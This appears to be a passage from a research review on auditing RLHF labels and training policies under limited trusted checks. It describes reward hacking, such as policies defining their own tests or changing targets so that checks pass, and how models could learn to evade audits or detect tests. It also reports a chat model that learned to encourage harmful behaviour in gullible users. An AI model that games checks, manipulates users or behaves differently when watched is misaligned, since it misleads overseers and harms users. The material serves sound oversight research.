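Every figure so far counts disagreements with an existing label. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6% of majority verdicts reversed depending on which raters supplied the labels. Their figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of single prompts from 0 to 100, so it doesn't measure preference labels.

To measure each rater's consistency, the researchers compared how much the rater's scores varied within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied in random groups of the same rater's scores. They then simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if the majority scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of the raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, while panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

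The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so dropping the others makes the dataset stricter as well as less noisy. If a developer hired auditors who resembled the consistent half, those auditors would find many "errors" by the remaining raters, nearly all of them harm scores that seemed too low.

The measure doesn't show whether the strict raters are right, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives a question about the risks of self-injury a 10 and a request for instructions a 90 will have more variation within the theme than one who gives both a 90. The measure could therefore count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering by such measures improves reward models.

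Their evidence from nearly identical items is harder to dismiss. When the same person scored two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the score pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. At least one of those scores must be a mistake or a momentary impression.

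The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored an identical exchange differently on separate occasions. They judged that 25 involved content, such as greetings, on which nobody would have a real preference. In another 14, the answer could reasonably look good or bad depending on what the rater had in mind. Only four seemed to come from confusion about the task or failure to read the answer. The researchers sorted the cases themselves and chose only those with large score differences, so these proportions don't describe ordinary labels. But the results suggest that carelessness is often not the best explanation when a rater and an auditor disagree.

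An auditor should therefore call a label wrong only when they can give a reason the rater would probably accept, such as an invented source or a dangerous instruction. Other disagreements should be counted separately. Song and colleagues' three arbitrator models had similar instructions and still agreed on only 38 errors, so the instruction alone is not enough to determine which disagreements are errors.

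### The findings side by side

| Data | Items re-judged | Who re-judged them | Time per item, where known | Original judgements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | About 450 random | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Song and colleagues) | – | 18.4% |
| HH-RLHF, test set | 450 flagged | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 31.5% |
| HH-RLHF, training set | 1,490 random; 350 random | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 14.9%; 19.7% |
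| HH-RLHF, training set | 8,500 flagged | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 32.4% |
| HelpSteer2, top-rated answers with a low-rated near-twin | 70 random unflagged pairs; 70 flagged pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 5.7%; 25.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 160 random battles | Graduate students (Chiang and colleagues) | 3–5 minutes | 17–27% |
| Chatbot Arena | 500 votes, selection unexplained | Surge AI | – | 52% |
| ChatGPT training answers rated flawless | Answers that CriticGPT criticized | Contractors who saw the criticism (McAleese and colleagues) | – | 24% |
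| ChatGPT training answers rated flawless | A separate set | Second contractors, unaided | – | 6% |
| Skywork's human-verified comparisons | Uncontroversial; potentially controversial | Language models guided by people | – | 13%; 23% |
| Grammar corrections labelled by models | 50 unanimous pairs; 50 split pairs | Four people, where they reached a consensus | – | 22.6%; 42.1% |
| PluriHarms harm ratings | Simulated panels of five | The more consistent half of the raters (Ghafouri and colleagues) | – | 18.6% of majority verdicts |

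The only known review time, 3–5 minutes, is closer to an unhurried rating than to a deep audit. A language model judged the largest random samples, and the random sample that people judged had only 160 battles. A developer can't learn from any of these rows how many labels an expert with 45 minutes would overturn.

### What companies disclose

The companies' papers describe individual checks, not a routine audit rate. OpenAI's paper discloses more than usual about its contractors' experience and about flaws in data it had already used. But a second rating of some "flawless" answers doesn't show what share of all labels is checked again or whether contractors know about the checks, and deterrence depends on both.

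Chatbot Arena has published a method for detecting suspicious voters that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Like an easy gold item, it tests only whether the voter is paying attention. In a test on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 normal users, the stricter setting caught 13 of the suspicious users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

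Commercial labelling platforms may have no single rate to disclose. Appen's customers, for example, each choose their own share of gold items. The dismissals that Cox's contractors described suggest that companies monitor the work, but they could do so without having an expert judge the answers again.

Outsiders can audit a public dataset, but the files often lack the information needed to explain what they find. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that such datasets often include timestamps, only sometimes identify raters, and usually lack records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks. Chiang and colleagues list 143 contributors for Anthropic's dataset. Without rater identities, an outsider can't tell whether a few of them produced most of the faulty labels.

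The missing records also matter for errors that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may drift in the same direction, for example towards answers that offer quick emotional reassurance. Checks based on agreement between raters would miss this drift. They present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and do not claim to have measured the effect. A company could test it by comparing deep audits of labels from the beginning and end of long shifts, but an outsider would need the shift records to do so.

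A company could publish useful audit results without revealing any prompts or answers. It could report how many labels it drew at random, how long the auditors spent, whether they knew the original choice, and how many labels they rejected for a checkable reason. Readers could then calculate an interval for the error rate and judge how much to trust it.

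## Training experiments with a limited budget of trusted checks

Researchers have also tested limited audits during language model training. These audits check the model's new answers rather than stored human labels. A small reward model or a simple automatic test stands in for the rater, and a larger reward model or a stricter test stands in for the auditor.

Unlike the error rate of a finished dataset, a policy's error rate can change with every update. If a bad answer earns a high score and no check catches it, the policy will produce more answers like it, so an early check can prevent many later errors. Telling raters about a penalty may make them more careful, but announcing the audit does not affect the policies in these experiments, because they learned only from the scores their answers received. The trusted checks were automatic, so the researchers could run them on every answer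 and see which errors a limited audit had missed.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that some trusted checks are unavoidable. Suppose a quick test accepts two kinds of answer, and only one kind is correct. Both earn the same reward, so training would go exactly the same way whichever kind was correct. A monitor that sees only the answers, rewards and updates therefore can't tell which kind to discourage, however much data it collects.

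### Random audits of a reward model's scores

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a policy and a reward model, both built on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The trusted score was the average of the scores from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. The small reward model and the trusted score ranked the same answer higher in about 80% of comparisons. At each training step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, which came to about 307,000 answers over 600 steps.

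Without audits, the reward model's score kept rising while the trusted score levelled off. By the end, 41% of the gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in the trusted score. The reward model gave higher scores to confident details, whether or not they were true. When the researchers asked about laws, novels and towns that don't exist, the trained policy invented details in 97% of cases, up from 83% before this training.

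In an audited run, each answer had a probability *π* of a check. An unchecked answer earned the reward model's score *r*. A checked answer earned

*t* − *F* × max(0, *r* − *t* − *τ*),

where *t* is the trusted score, *F* sets the size of the fine, and *τ* is a tolerance for overrated answers. The researchers measured all scores in standard deviations and set *τ* so that the fine would have applied to only the most overrated 10% of answers before training.

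Suppose *τ* is 1, and an answer has a reward-model score of 2 and a trusted score of 0.5. The reward model overrates it by 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the tolerance. The answer earns 2 if it isn't checked. A check lowers its reward to −2 if *F* = 5, and to −24.5 if *F* = 50. The average fine is 0.5 both with *F* = 5 and an audit rate of 20%, and with *F* = 50 and an audit rate of 2%. Wang and colleagues kept *πF* at 1 in this way and compared three audit rates.

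Because audits put the trusted score into training, it could no longer measure the result neutrally. The researchers instead had two other language models compare the final policy's answers to 300 prompts with answers from before this training.

| Audit | *F* | Checks per run | How often the judges preferred the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 66.6% |
| Random 2% | 50 | about 6,100 | 67.2% |
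| Random 5% | 20 | about 15,400 | 70.9% |
| Random 20% | 5 | about 61,400 | 71.4% |
| Random 5%, trusted score but no fine | 0 | about 15,400 | 68.0% |
| Targeted, 8.2% in practice | 20 | about 25,200 | 73.1% |
| Every answer, trusted score only | – | about 307,000 | 75.7% |

Across the three random audits with fines, the judges' preference rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). This contradicts Becker's claim, applied to training, that only the average penalty matters. Most of the increase came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of checks but added only half a percentage point, although the shape of the curve is uncertain with three runs at each rate.

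Auditing 2% of answers did barely better than no audit on the judges' measure. But with these audits, 20% of the reward-model gain had no matching gain in the trusted score, down from 41% without audits, so a developer who watched only the scores would have thought the rare audits were working well.

### Fines, trusted scores and noisy updates

A higher audit rate spreads the same fine over more answers and also replaces more of the reward model's scores with trusted ones. In the example above, this replacement alone lowers the answer's average reward by 0.3 at an audit rate of 20% and by 0.03 at 2%.

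At a 5% audit rate, the trusted score without a fine improved on no audit by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when checks also carried a fine. So the fine probably produced most of the benefit at that rate. The researchers did not repeat the run without fines at 20%, where the extra trusted scores would matter more.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of frequent checks to steadier updates. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly an update makes that answer more or less likely. The lowest advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 when 20% of answers were audited and −28.7 when 2% were. At the 2% rate, each step included checks on only about ten of its 512 answers, and a few large fines could outweigh everything else the policy should have learned from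 that step.

This explanation is plausible, but no run tested it separately, for example by limiting the largest advantages while keeping the audit rate at 2%. Rare, severe penalties fail with people for different reasons, which involve lost wages and a dislike of risk. Those reasons don't apply to a policy, but it can still learn badly from an erratic signal.

Two common remedies that need no trusted checks did worse than doing nothing. Penalizing long answers lowered the judges' preference to 60.4%, and using the lower of two reward models' scores as the reward lowered it to 61.4%.

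### Targeted audits and the threshold test

For the targeted audit, the researchers used a second small reward model, built on a Llama model. They checked an answer whenever the main reward model's score exceeded the second model's by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that the rule would have selected 5% of answers before training.

The targeted audit had the best result of any partial audit, but it used more checks than planned. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Per thousand checks, the targeted audit improved the judges' preference by 0.26 points and the random 5% audit by 0.28. The targeted audit's total improvement was 2.3 points larger, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3. Targeting therefore had no clear advantage per check, though the study doesn't show that random audits are better, and random audits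 do use a predictable number of checks.

A fixed threshold also lets the policy keep some unearned reward, because no check follows when the two reward models disagree by slightly less than the threshold. Tax economists look for similar behaviour by counting taxpayers who report an income just below the point where a higher rate begins.

The researchers applied this test to the answers written after step 100. They sorted the answers into narrow bands by how much the reward models disagreed, and fitted a smooth curve to the number of answers in each band away from the threshold. They then compared the curve with the actual number of answers within 0.25 standard deviations below the threshold.

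| Audit | Extra answers just below the threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 3.7% | 0.1% to 7.5% |
| Random | 0.1% | −1.1% to 1.3% |
| Difference | 3.6 points | −0.2 to 7.6 points |

The interval for the difference includes zero, so this is weak evidence of avoidance. Any avoidance was also small, since the audit rate rose. It would have fallen if the policy had learned to escape the targeted audit on a large scale.

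### Programs that pass a test without solving the problem

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found a much larger advantage for targeting. Their policies wrote programs, which an automatic test passed or failed. Some programs passed without solving the problem, and these false passes earned as much reward as correct answers unless a stricter, trusted test caught them.

The first set of experiments used LeetCode programming problems in a training environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda introduced in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. A model can cheat by defining its own test function, which the grader runs. The trusted check runs the problem's real tests. Li and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model that was already cheating successfully in 24% of its answers, and trained it for 40 more steps. At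 each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems.

The researchers set a budget of trusted checks for one third of the passing answers and compared three rules for choosing which ones to check. Under the best rule, they went through the 16 groups of answers from fewest passes to most, checking every passing answer in each group until the budget ran out. Under the other two, they checked whole groups in random order or picked individual passing answers at random. A caught false pass received the same penalty under all three rules.

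| Answers checked | False passes in the last ten steps | Trusted checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Single passing answers at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

The ranges cover three runs of each rule. Checking the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated false passes within about ten steps. It also took about half as many checks, because the budget was set as a share of the passing answers, and fewer answers passed as the policy stopped cheating.

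The table understates the difference in behaviour because many programs that defined their own tests also solved the problem, and the trusted check counted them as correct. In the last ten steps, 84–95% of programs tried to define their own tests when audits took groups in random order, compared with less than 0.4% when audits began with the groups that had the fewest passes. The policies solved about as many new problems under both rules, so the cheating could not be detected from their accuracy.

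### Why some checks are worth more than others

The training method in these experiments calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that a group has eight answers, and that every answer that passes is a false pass. If only one passes, it stands far above the seven failures and training reinforces it strongly. If six pass, each is only a little better than average. Li and colleagues' formula for the advantage of a passing answer, with *K* answers in the group and *k* passes, is

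√((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*)/(*Kk*)).

Their penalty reverses this effect. In LeetCode, a false pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. They gave a caught false pass −2.5, so it scored 3 points below an ordinary failure instead of 3 points above.

| Passes among eight answers | Advantage of each uncaught false pass | Advantage once the whole group is checked | Change per check |
|---|---|---|---|
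| 1 | +2.47 | −2.47 | 4.95 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −1.62 | 3.24 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 1.87 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −0.54 | 1.08 |

A check in the group with one pass therefore changes the update more than four times as much as a check in the group with six. Checks in low-pass groups were also more likely to catch a false pass. In the first five steps, 55–63% of them did, compared with 44–46% of checks made on groups in random order.

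Li and colleagues prove that starting with the fewest passes is the best rule of its kind if the value of a check doesn't increase with the number of passes. They measure this value by how much the average update still favours false passes. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of this measure at the start of training correctly predicted whether false passes would nearly disappear or persist. The researchers recorded the prediction in advance for 16 of the 39 runs, and 13 of those predictions held. However, one rule that looked better by this measure trained worse.

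The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. If a caught false pass received only the reward for a failure, a group whose passes were all false would have eight equal rewards, so the policy would learn nothing from it. With this weaker penalty, checking the eight lowest-pass groups in each step left false passes at 46%, no better than checking eight random groups. With the full penalty, the same selection rule reduced them to 0.04%. Each result comes from a single run.

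The checks also needed a minimum budget to be useful. Checking 20% of passing answers, starting with the groups with the lowest pass rates, reduced false passes below 0.3% in both runs. Checking 10% left them at 40% and 45%. With a penalty of −11.5 instead of −2.5, checking 10% seemed to work at first, and false passes fell to 2% around the middle of the run. They then rose to 10% by the end and to 45% within ten steps of further training.

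A related experiment suggests that the principle applies beyond cheating on tests. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems by treating each model's most common answer as correct. The models improved at first, then collapsed because training reinforced their own mistakes. With a limited supply of true answers, correcting a random selection of mistakes still ended in collapse. Correcting the mistakes that would most change the training update helped more. That comparison used the true answers to choose which mistakes to correct, so it shows what an ideal rule could do. The researchers' practical version has to predict which corrections will matter.

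### The cost of noisy corrections

Li and colleagues' second set of experiments used the task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model must combine several given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5, 7 and a target of 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. It writes its expression and the target in one file and a test in another. The usual way to cheat is to write any expression, such as 3 + 5 + 7, and change the target to match, in this case to 15. The trusted check compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

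This experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model that started with about 25% false passes, and the budget allowed trusted checks on 28% of passing answers. Checking the groups with the lowest pass rates first again nearly ended the cheating. Checking groups in random order left false passes at 50%, though only one run tested this.

This task also allowed a test of inverse-propensity weighting, which enlarges each correction to make up for the answers that nobody checked. A false pass earned 1.2, and a full audit would have lowered its reward to −0.8. With only 28% of passing answers checked at random, a caught false pass had to receive

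1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94.

The average reward for a false pass is still −0.8, because 28% of false passes receive −5.94 and the rest keep 1.2. But two identical false passes can now receive very different rewards, depending on the random draw.

The weighting stopped the cheating, with false passes below 1% by the end of all three runs. But on new problems, the policies were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate than those trained by checking the lowest-pass groups first. Some of the less accurate policies had started to write answers that ran past the length limit, but the gap was still 4.5 to 5.9 points among completed answers.

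The researchers then tested whether the accuracy loss came from the correction's target or from its noise. They used a second weighted correction, which adjusted the advantages of a whole group instead of the reward of one answer. Like the first correction, it matches a full audit on average, and it also lost accuracy, by 8.0 to 11.5 points. An actual full audit stayed within about two points of the lowest-pass rule. The loss therefore came from estimating the full audit's update with a few randomly placed checks, not from targeting that update.

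The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by giving groups with fewer passes a higher chance of an audit and weighting the corrections accordingly. This raised accuracy by 6.8 points, to within about one point of the lowest-pass rule. They tried this in only one run, and they don't know which part of the noise lowers accuracy.

Weighting single answers works even worse if the training method also divides by each group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four false passes and four failures, and a check catches one false pass, which then gets a reward of −5.94. That reward is so low that every other answer in the group is above average. The caught answer has an advantage of −2.42, the failures have +0.17, and the three uncaught false passes have +0.59, so training reinforces them. In a single run with this division, false passes remained at 19%. Li and colleagues therefore left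 it out of the main comparison.

The result suggests caution when training on the findings of a label audit. In an audit of 865 labels out of 100,000, inverse-propensity weighting counts each detected error about 116 times. This is correct for estimating the error rate, but a reward model trained with the same weights would depend heavily on about 87 corrected comparisons.

### A quarter of the checks on a simple task

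Moya and colleagues got good results from few checks by changing the update directly instead of the rewards. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to turn six digits into a 12-digit answer using a table of replacement rules. The quick test covered only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the policy could pass by copying the hint.

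Before this training, 30.5% of answers to new prompts were correct and 39.1% were false passes. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed the quick test, but only 2.2% were correct.

The audited version had four steps in each round:

1. The policy wrote 16 answers, and the trusted check examined each accepted answer with a fixed probability.
2. From the false passes it found, the method estimated which change to the model's parameters would make false passes more likely.
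3. It removed the part of that change that would also make the quick test accept more answers. Moving against what remained should turn false passes into correct answers without lowering the acceptance rate.
4. After the ordinary training update, it moved the parameters in the opposite direction to the remaining change, by at least as much as the ordinary update had moved them.

Averaged over five runs, 97.2% of the final answers were correct when every accepted answer was checked, and 95.2% were correct when a quarter were checked. Checking only a quarter reduced the average number of checks per run from 293 to 72. Checking half gave 93.9%, which is lower than the result for a quarter, so the small differences between audit rates may be chance.

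The third step mattered less than the theory might suggest. Without it, the policy reached 96.1% with a quarter of accepted answers checked. The step mainly sped up training. With full checking, 85% of answers were correct after five rounds with the step and 66% without it.

Moya and colleagues also used inverse-propensity weighting, apparently without the harm that Li and colleagues found. But their method gave every checked answer the same weight and then rescaled the whole correction to a fixed length, which cancels the weight. A smaller audit rate still makes the direction of the correction less certain but doesn't make the correction larger. Moya and colleagues warn that small audit probabilities can lead to noisy estimates.

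The task was also unusually easy to audit. Copying the hint was the obvious way to cheat, so a few examples could show which behaviour to discourage. The method did not transfer well to Countdown-Code. When Li and colleagues applied the original rule there, it ruined the policy in a single training step. An adapted version left false passes at 65%, and the same version without the method's third step left them at 15%. They ran each adaptation only once, and the original theory doesn't cover their changes.

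If each check were a 45-minute deep audit, the 72 checks would take 54 hours, the lowest-pass rule on LeetCode would take about 1,000 hours, and the random 5% audit of the reward model's scores would take about 11,500 hours.

### Why random checks helped in one study and failed in another

Random checks on 5% of answers improved the policy trained against a reward model, but random checks on a third of passing answers did little to improve the policy that wrote LeetCode programs. The two experiments differed in at least four relevant ways.

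| Difference | Reward-model experiment | LeetCode experiment | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the penalty | Large enough on average to cancel the gain from extra unearned score | Too small under random checks to make cheating unprofitable | Tested in part |
| How a correction enters the update | At full size | Rescaled within each group | Tested, mostly in single runs |
| Starting point | Before any training against the reward model | 24% false passes | Suggestive |
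| Type of reward | A score that varies by degrees | Pass or fail | None |

The penalty probably explains a large part of the conflict. In LeetCode, an uncaught false pass earned a reward of 3.5 and a caught one −2.5. With a third of passes checked at random, a false pass earned about 1.5 on average, while an honest failure earned 0.5, so cheating was still the better choice whenever the policy couldn't solve the problem. With that penalty, random checks would have to cover more than half of the passing answers to make a false pass earn less on average than an honest failure.

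In the reward-model experiment, Wang, Du and colleagues set the fine much higher relative to the audit rate. At a 5% audit rate, an answer already past the tolerance gained 0.95 on average from one more unit of unearned score and lost 1 through the fine, so chasing more unearned score led to a small net loss.

Countdown-Code provides a partial test of this explanation. Random checks with a penalty of −0.8 left false passes at 50%, while a larger penalty of −5.94 reduced them to less than 1%. Random selection can therefore nearly eliminate cheating if the penalty is large enough, although accuracy fell in this experiment. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the first audit checked whole groups and divided by the group's standard deviation, while the second checked single answers without that division.

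But a larger penalty doesn't always produce a larger correction. In a group of 16 answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage at or above −3.75, however severe the penalty. The reward-model experiment had no such limit, so its advantages could reach −28.7. Li and colleagues compared two approaches with a budget of 10% of passing answers. The penalty of −11.5 eventually failed, but when they left the penalty at −2.5 and multiplied the resulting change in the advantages by 3.1, false passes fell to 0.04%. Each result comes from one run.

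They also compared two kinds of random check on LeetCode, both with a penalty of −11.5 and an audit rate of 40%. Checking whole groups did not suppress false passes in either run. Checking single answers suppressed them in one run and left them at 14% in the other. The same average penalty can therefore have different effects, depending on how the checks are distributed within a group.

Audits may work better if they begin early, but the evidence for this is less direct. With a budget of 20%, Li and colleagues nearly ended false passes by checking the lowest-pass groups from step 80 of an unaudited run. When they started from step 120, by which time cheating was probably more common, false passes remained at 31%. They didn't vary the starting point for random checks.

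Nobody has tested whether the type of reward matters. With a reward model, a check can change the reward even for a fairly good answer, because the trusted score will usually differ a little from the reward model's. With a pass-or-fail test, a check changes the reward only when it catches a false pass. Random checks may therefore waste less effort when the reward is a graded score. To find out, researchers would have to run the same random and targeted audits with both types of reward, keeping the starting policy, average penalty and update rule fixed.

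Reward models trained on preference labels give graded scores, so the reward-model experiment is the closer match for ordinary RLHF. But some errors that auditors look for in a deep audit, such as an invented source, are more like a false pass. If the reward model scores an answer with an invented source as highly as a sound one, a developer can use the same calculation as for LeetCode to check whether inventing the source still brings a net gain in reward after the average penalty.

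## Whether models can learn which items are likely to be audited

Audit results are evidence about unaudited work only if that work would have been the same under audit. This condition could fail if a model can tell that an auditor will check the particular answer it is writing, or if it learns that auditors check some types of item, such as medical questions, more often than others.

Whether a model could tell that a particular answer will be audited depends on when the items are drawn. If a computer draws them after the policy has written both answers and the rater has submitted the label, the policy has nothing to detect while it is writing. This is always true when a finished dataset is audited. If some types of prompt, such as medical ones, are audited more often, the policy can still recognize those types because it reads every prompt.

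### The bias when the draw is not secret

Count an item as an error if its label favours the worse answer. The policy affects this rate because raters make more mistakes when bad answers are more convincing. Let *ε* be the audit rate, *m*₁ the error rate on audited items and *m*₀ the error rate on the rest. The true error rate is

*εm*₁ + (1 − *ε*)*m*₀.

The auditor sees only audited items, so the estimate is *m*₁ on average. It understates the true rate by

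*εm*₁ + (1 − *ε*)*m*₀ − *m*₁ = (1 − *ε*)(*m*₀ − *m*₁).

If the developer audits 5% of items (*ε*), and the error rate is 2% on audited items (*m*₁) and 12% on the rest (*m*₀), the developer will report an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 11.5%. Increasing the number of checks from 1,000 to 10,000 only narrows the margin of error around the wrong estimate, from 0.9 points to 0.3. Auditing half of all items would still give an estimate of 2%, when the true rate would be 7%. Inverse-propensity weighting can't fix the problem either, because it corrects for how often items are chosen, not for a difference in behaviour between chosen and unchosen items.

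*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves that a random audit of an AI agent is sure to give an unbiased estimate of the error rate only if nothing the agent observes before it acts carries information about which items are selected for audit.

A developer who doubts an earlier audit can test it with a late one. In the example, checking 100 items drawn afterwards from those the earlier audit skipped would find about 12 errors instead of the expected two. Twelve errors in 100 checks give an exact 95% interval of 6.4% to 20.0% for the error rate, which rules out the expected 2%.

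### When auditors check some types more often

Suppose a project audits 4% of its 20,000 medical comparisons and 0.1% of its 80,000 everyday ones. At first, 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. After several rounds of training, the error rate has fallen to 2% for medical comparisons and risen to 12% for everyday ones.

| | Medical | Everyday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per round | 800 | 80 | 880 |
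| Wrong labels, first round | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors the auditor finds, on average | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Wrong labels, later round | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Errors the auditor finds, on average | 16 | 9.6 | 25.6 |

The raw error rate in the audits has dropped from 10% to 2.9%, although the number of wrong labels hasn't changed. Because the developer knows both audit rates, it can recover the true number by counting each medical error found in the audits 25 times and each everyday error 1,000 times, which gives 400 + 9,600 = 10,000 wrong labels.

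The weighted estimate is unbiased but noisy. Nearly all of it comes from about ten everyday errors, so its margin of error is 5.7 points, compared with 2 points for a simple random audit of the same size. The developer would also have trouble seeing where the problem is, because they would notice medical errors falling from 80 to 16, but a rise in everyday errors from eight to nine or ten would look like chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the everyday error rate from 10% to 12%, the auditor would need about 3,800 everyday checks in each round.

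### How this could happen without any awareness

A policy's errors can collect on rarely audited types of item even if the policy has no information about the audits. Labels corrected by audits can make the reward model more accurate on frequently audited types than on others, and the policy learns from that reward model.

In the earlier example, one answer contains an invented statistic, and only 30% of careful raters pick the sound answer, compared with 90% of auditors. Suppose the auditor's choice replaces the rater's label on half of the medical items of this kind and on 1% of the everyday ones. The labels will favour the sound answer on 60% of the medical items and 31% of the everyday ones. A reward model that learns these frequencies will score the sound answer higher on medical items and the one with the invented statistic higher on everyday ones.

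If the policy originally invented statistics in 20% of its answers, the formula for the ideal policy gives the following results, where *β* again measures how strongly training favours high scores.

| Type of item | Labels the auditor replaces | Answers with an invented statistic at *β* = 1 | At *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 50% | 14% | 7% |
| Everyday | 1% | 36% | 74% |
| Either type, with no audits | 0% | 37% | 76% |

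In this calculation, the audits reduce the medical errors, while the everyday errors grow about as much as they would have without audits (last row). Errors would move from medical to everyday answers only if something connected the two types, such as a fixed limit on how far the policy may drift overall. If training then changed the medical answers less, more of that limit would be left for changing the everyday ones.

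In this example, the auditor would also have to replace more than a third of the labels before the reward model scored the sound medical answer above the one with the invented statistic. At an audit rate of 4%, the labels would favour the sound answer only 32% of the time, and the reward model would still score it lower. A small audit could have a comparable effect only if the developer also applied its findings to unaudited medical labels.

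A reward model might also apply what it learns from audits of medical answers to other subjects, which would make uneven audits much less of a worry. A model that can recognise invented statistics could penalise them in any subject, but one that can't check facts may learn only to penalise statistics in medical answers.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that policies learn whichever errors their reward model rewards. They trained the same starting policy against two reward models that were equally accurate on comparisons they hadn't seen (79.8%) and couldn't check facts. The first led the policy to invent details in 97% of answers about things that don't exist. The second, built on Llama, scored displays of diligence higher, such as explaining how to look something up. Training against it reduced invented details from 83% to 17% of answers, but the policy also left 67% of ordinary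 factual questions unanswered, up from 10%.

Neither reward model penalized flattery, in which an answer accepts a user's wrong suggestion, but neither scored it much higher, and the policies' tendency to flatter barely changed. So an error that a reward model neither penalizes nor strongly rewards may persist without growing. Rarely audited types are most at risk when raters prefer the wrong answer, as they do with the invented statistics.

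Reward models trained on more trusted labels were also harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues picked the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 64. The share of the gain in reward-model score that had no matching gain in the trusted score was 42% when the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by the trusted score, and 17% when it was trained on 80,000. They didn't vary the number of trusted labels by prompt type, so the study supports each step of the explanation but doesn't test the whole explanation.

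### A model that treated some users differently

The closest experiment on behaviour that depends on visible cues varied the type of user rather than the type of audit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in to the temptation.

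Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the background didn't describe those users as gullible. Training did not reward avoiding checks, but treating the two groups differently earned the best ratings, and the prompt contained enough information to tell them apart. When asked to write out its reasoning, a trained model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, although written reasoning is not a reliable guide to why a model acts as it does.

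Public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. A random audit of real conversations would have been more likely to reveal the problem. If every conversation with the 2% of users went wrong, checking 865 conversations would find about 17 of them, and checking even 100 would have an 87% chance of finding at least one.

Williams and colleagues also tried mixing publicly available safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Uneven audits carry a similar risk, since corrections to one type of item can improve results on similar tests without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

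The simulated users were cruder than real people, and Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target. Unless raters write the prompts themselves, a policy has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Similarly, if the audit sample is drawn late, the policy has no information about whether an auditor will read its answer, but it does have information about the question's topic.

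### Whether models recognise tests

Researchers have much more often studied a related ability, telling tests from real use. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. The best overall score on the 2025 benchmark that *EvalDetectBench* extends was 0.83, though the transcripts were different. These figures are best read as upper limits, because a model that can sort transcripts when asked may not otherwise consider the question.

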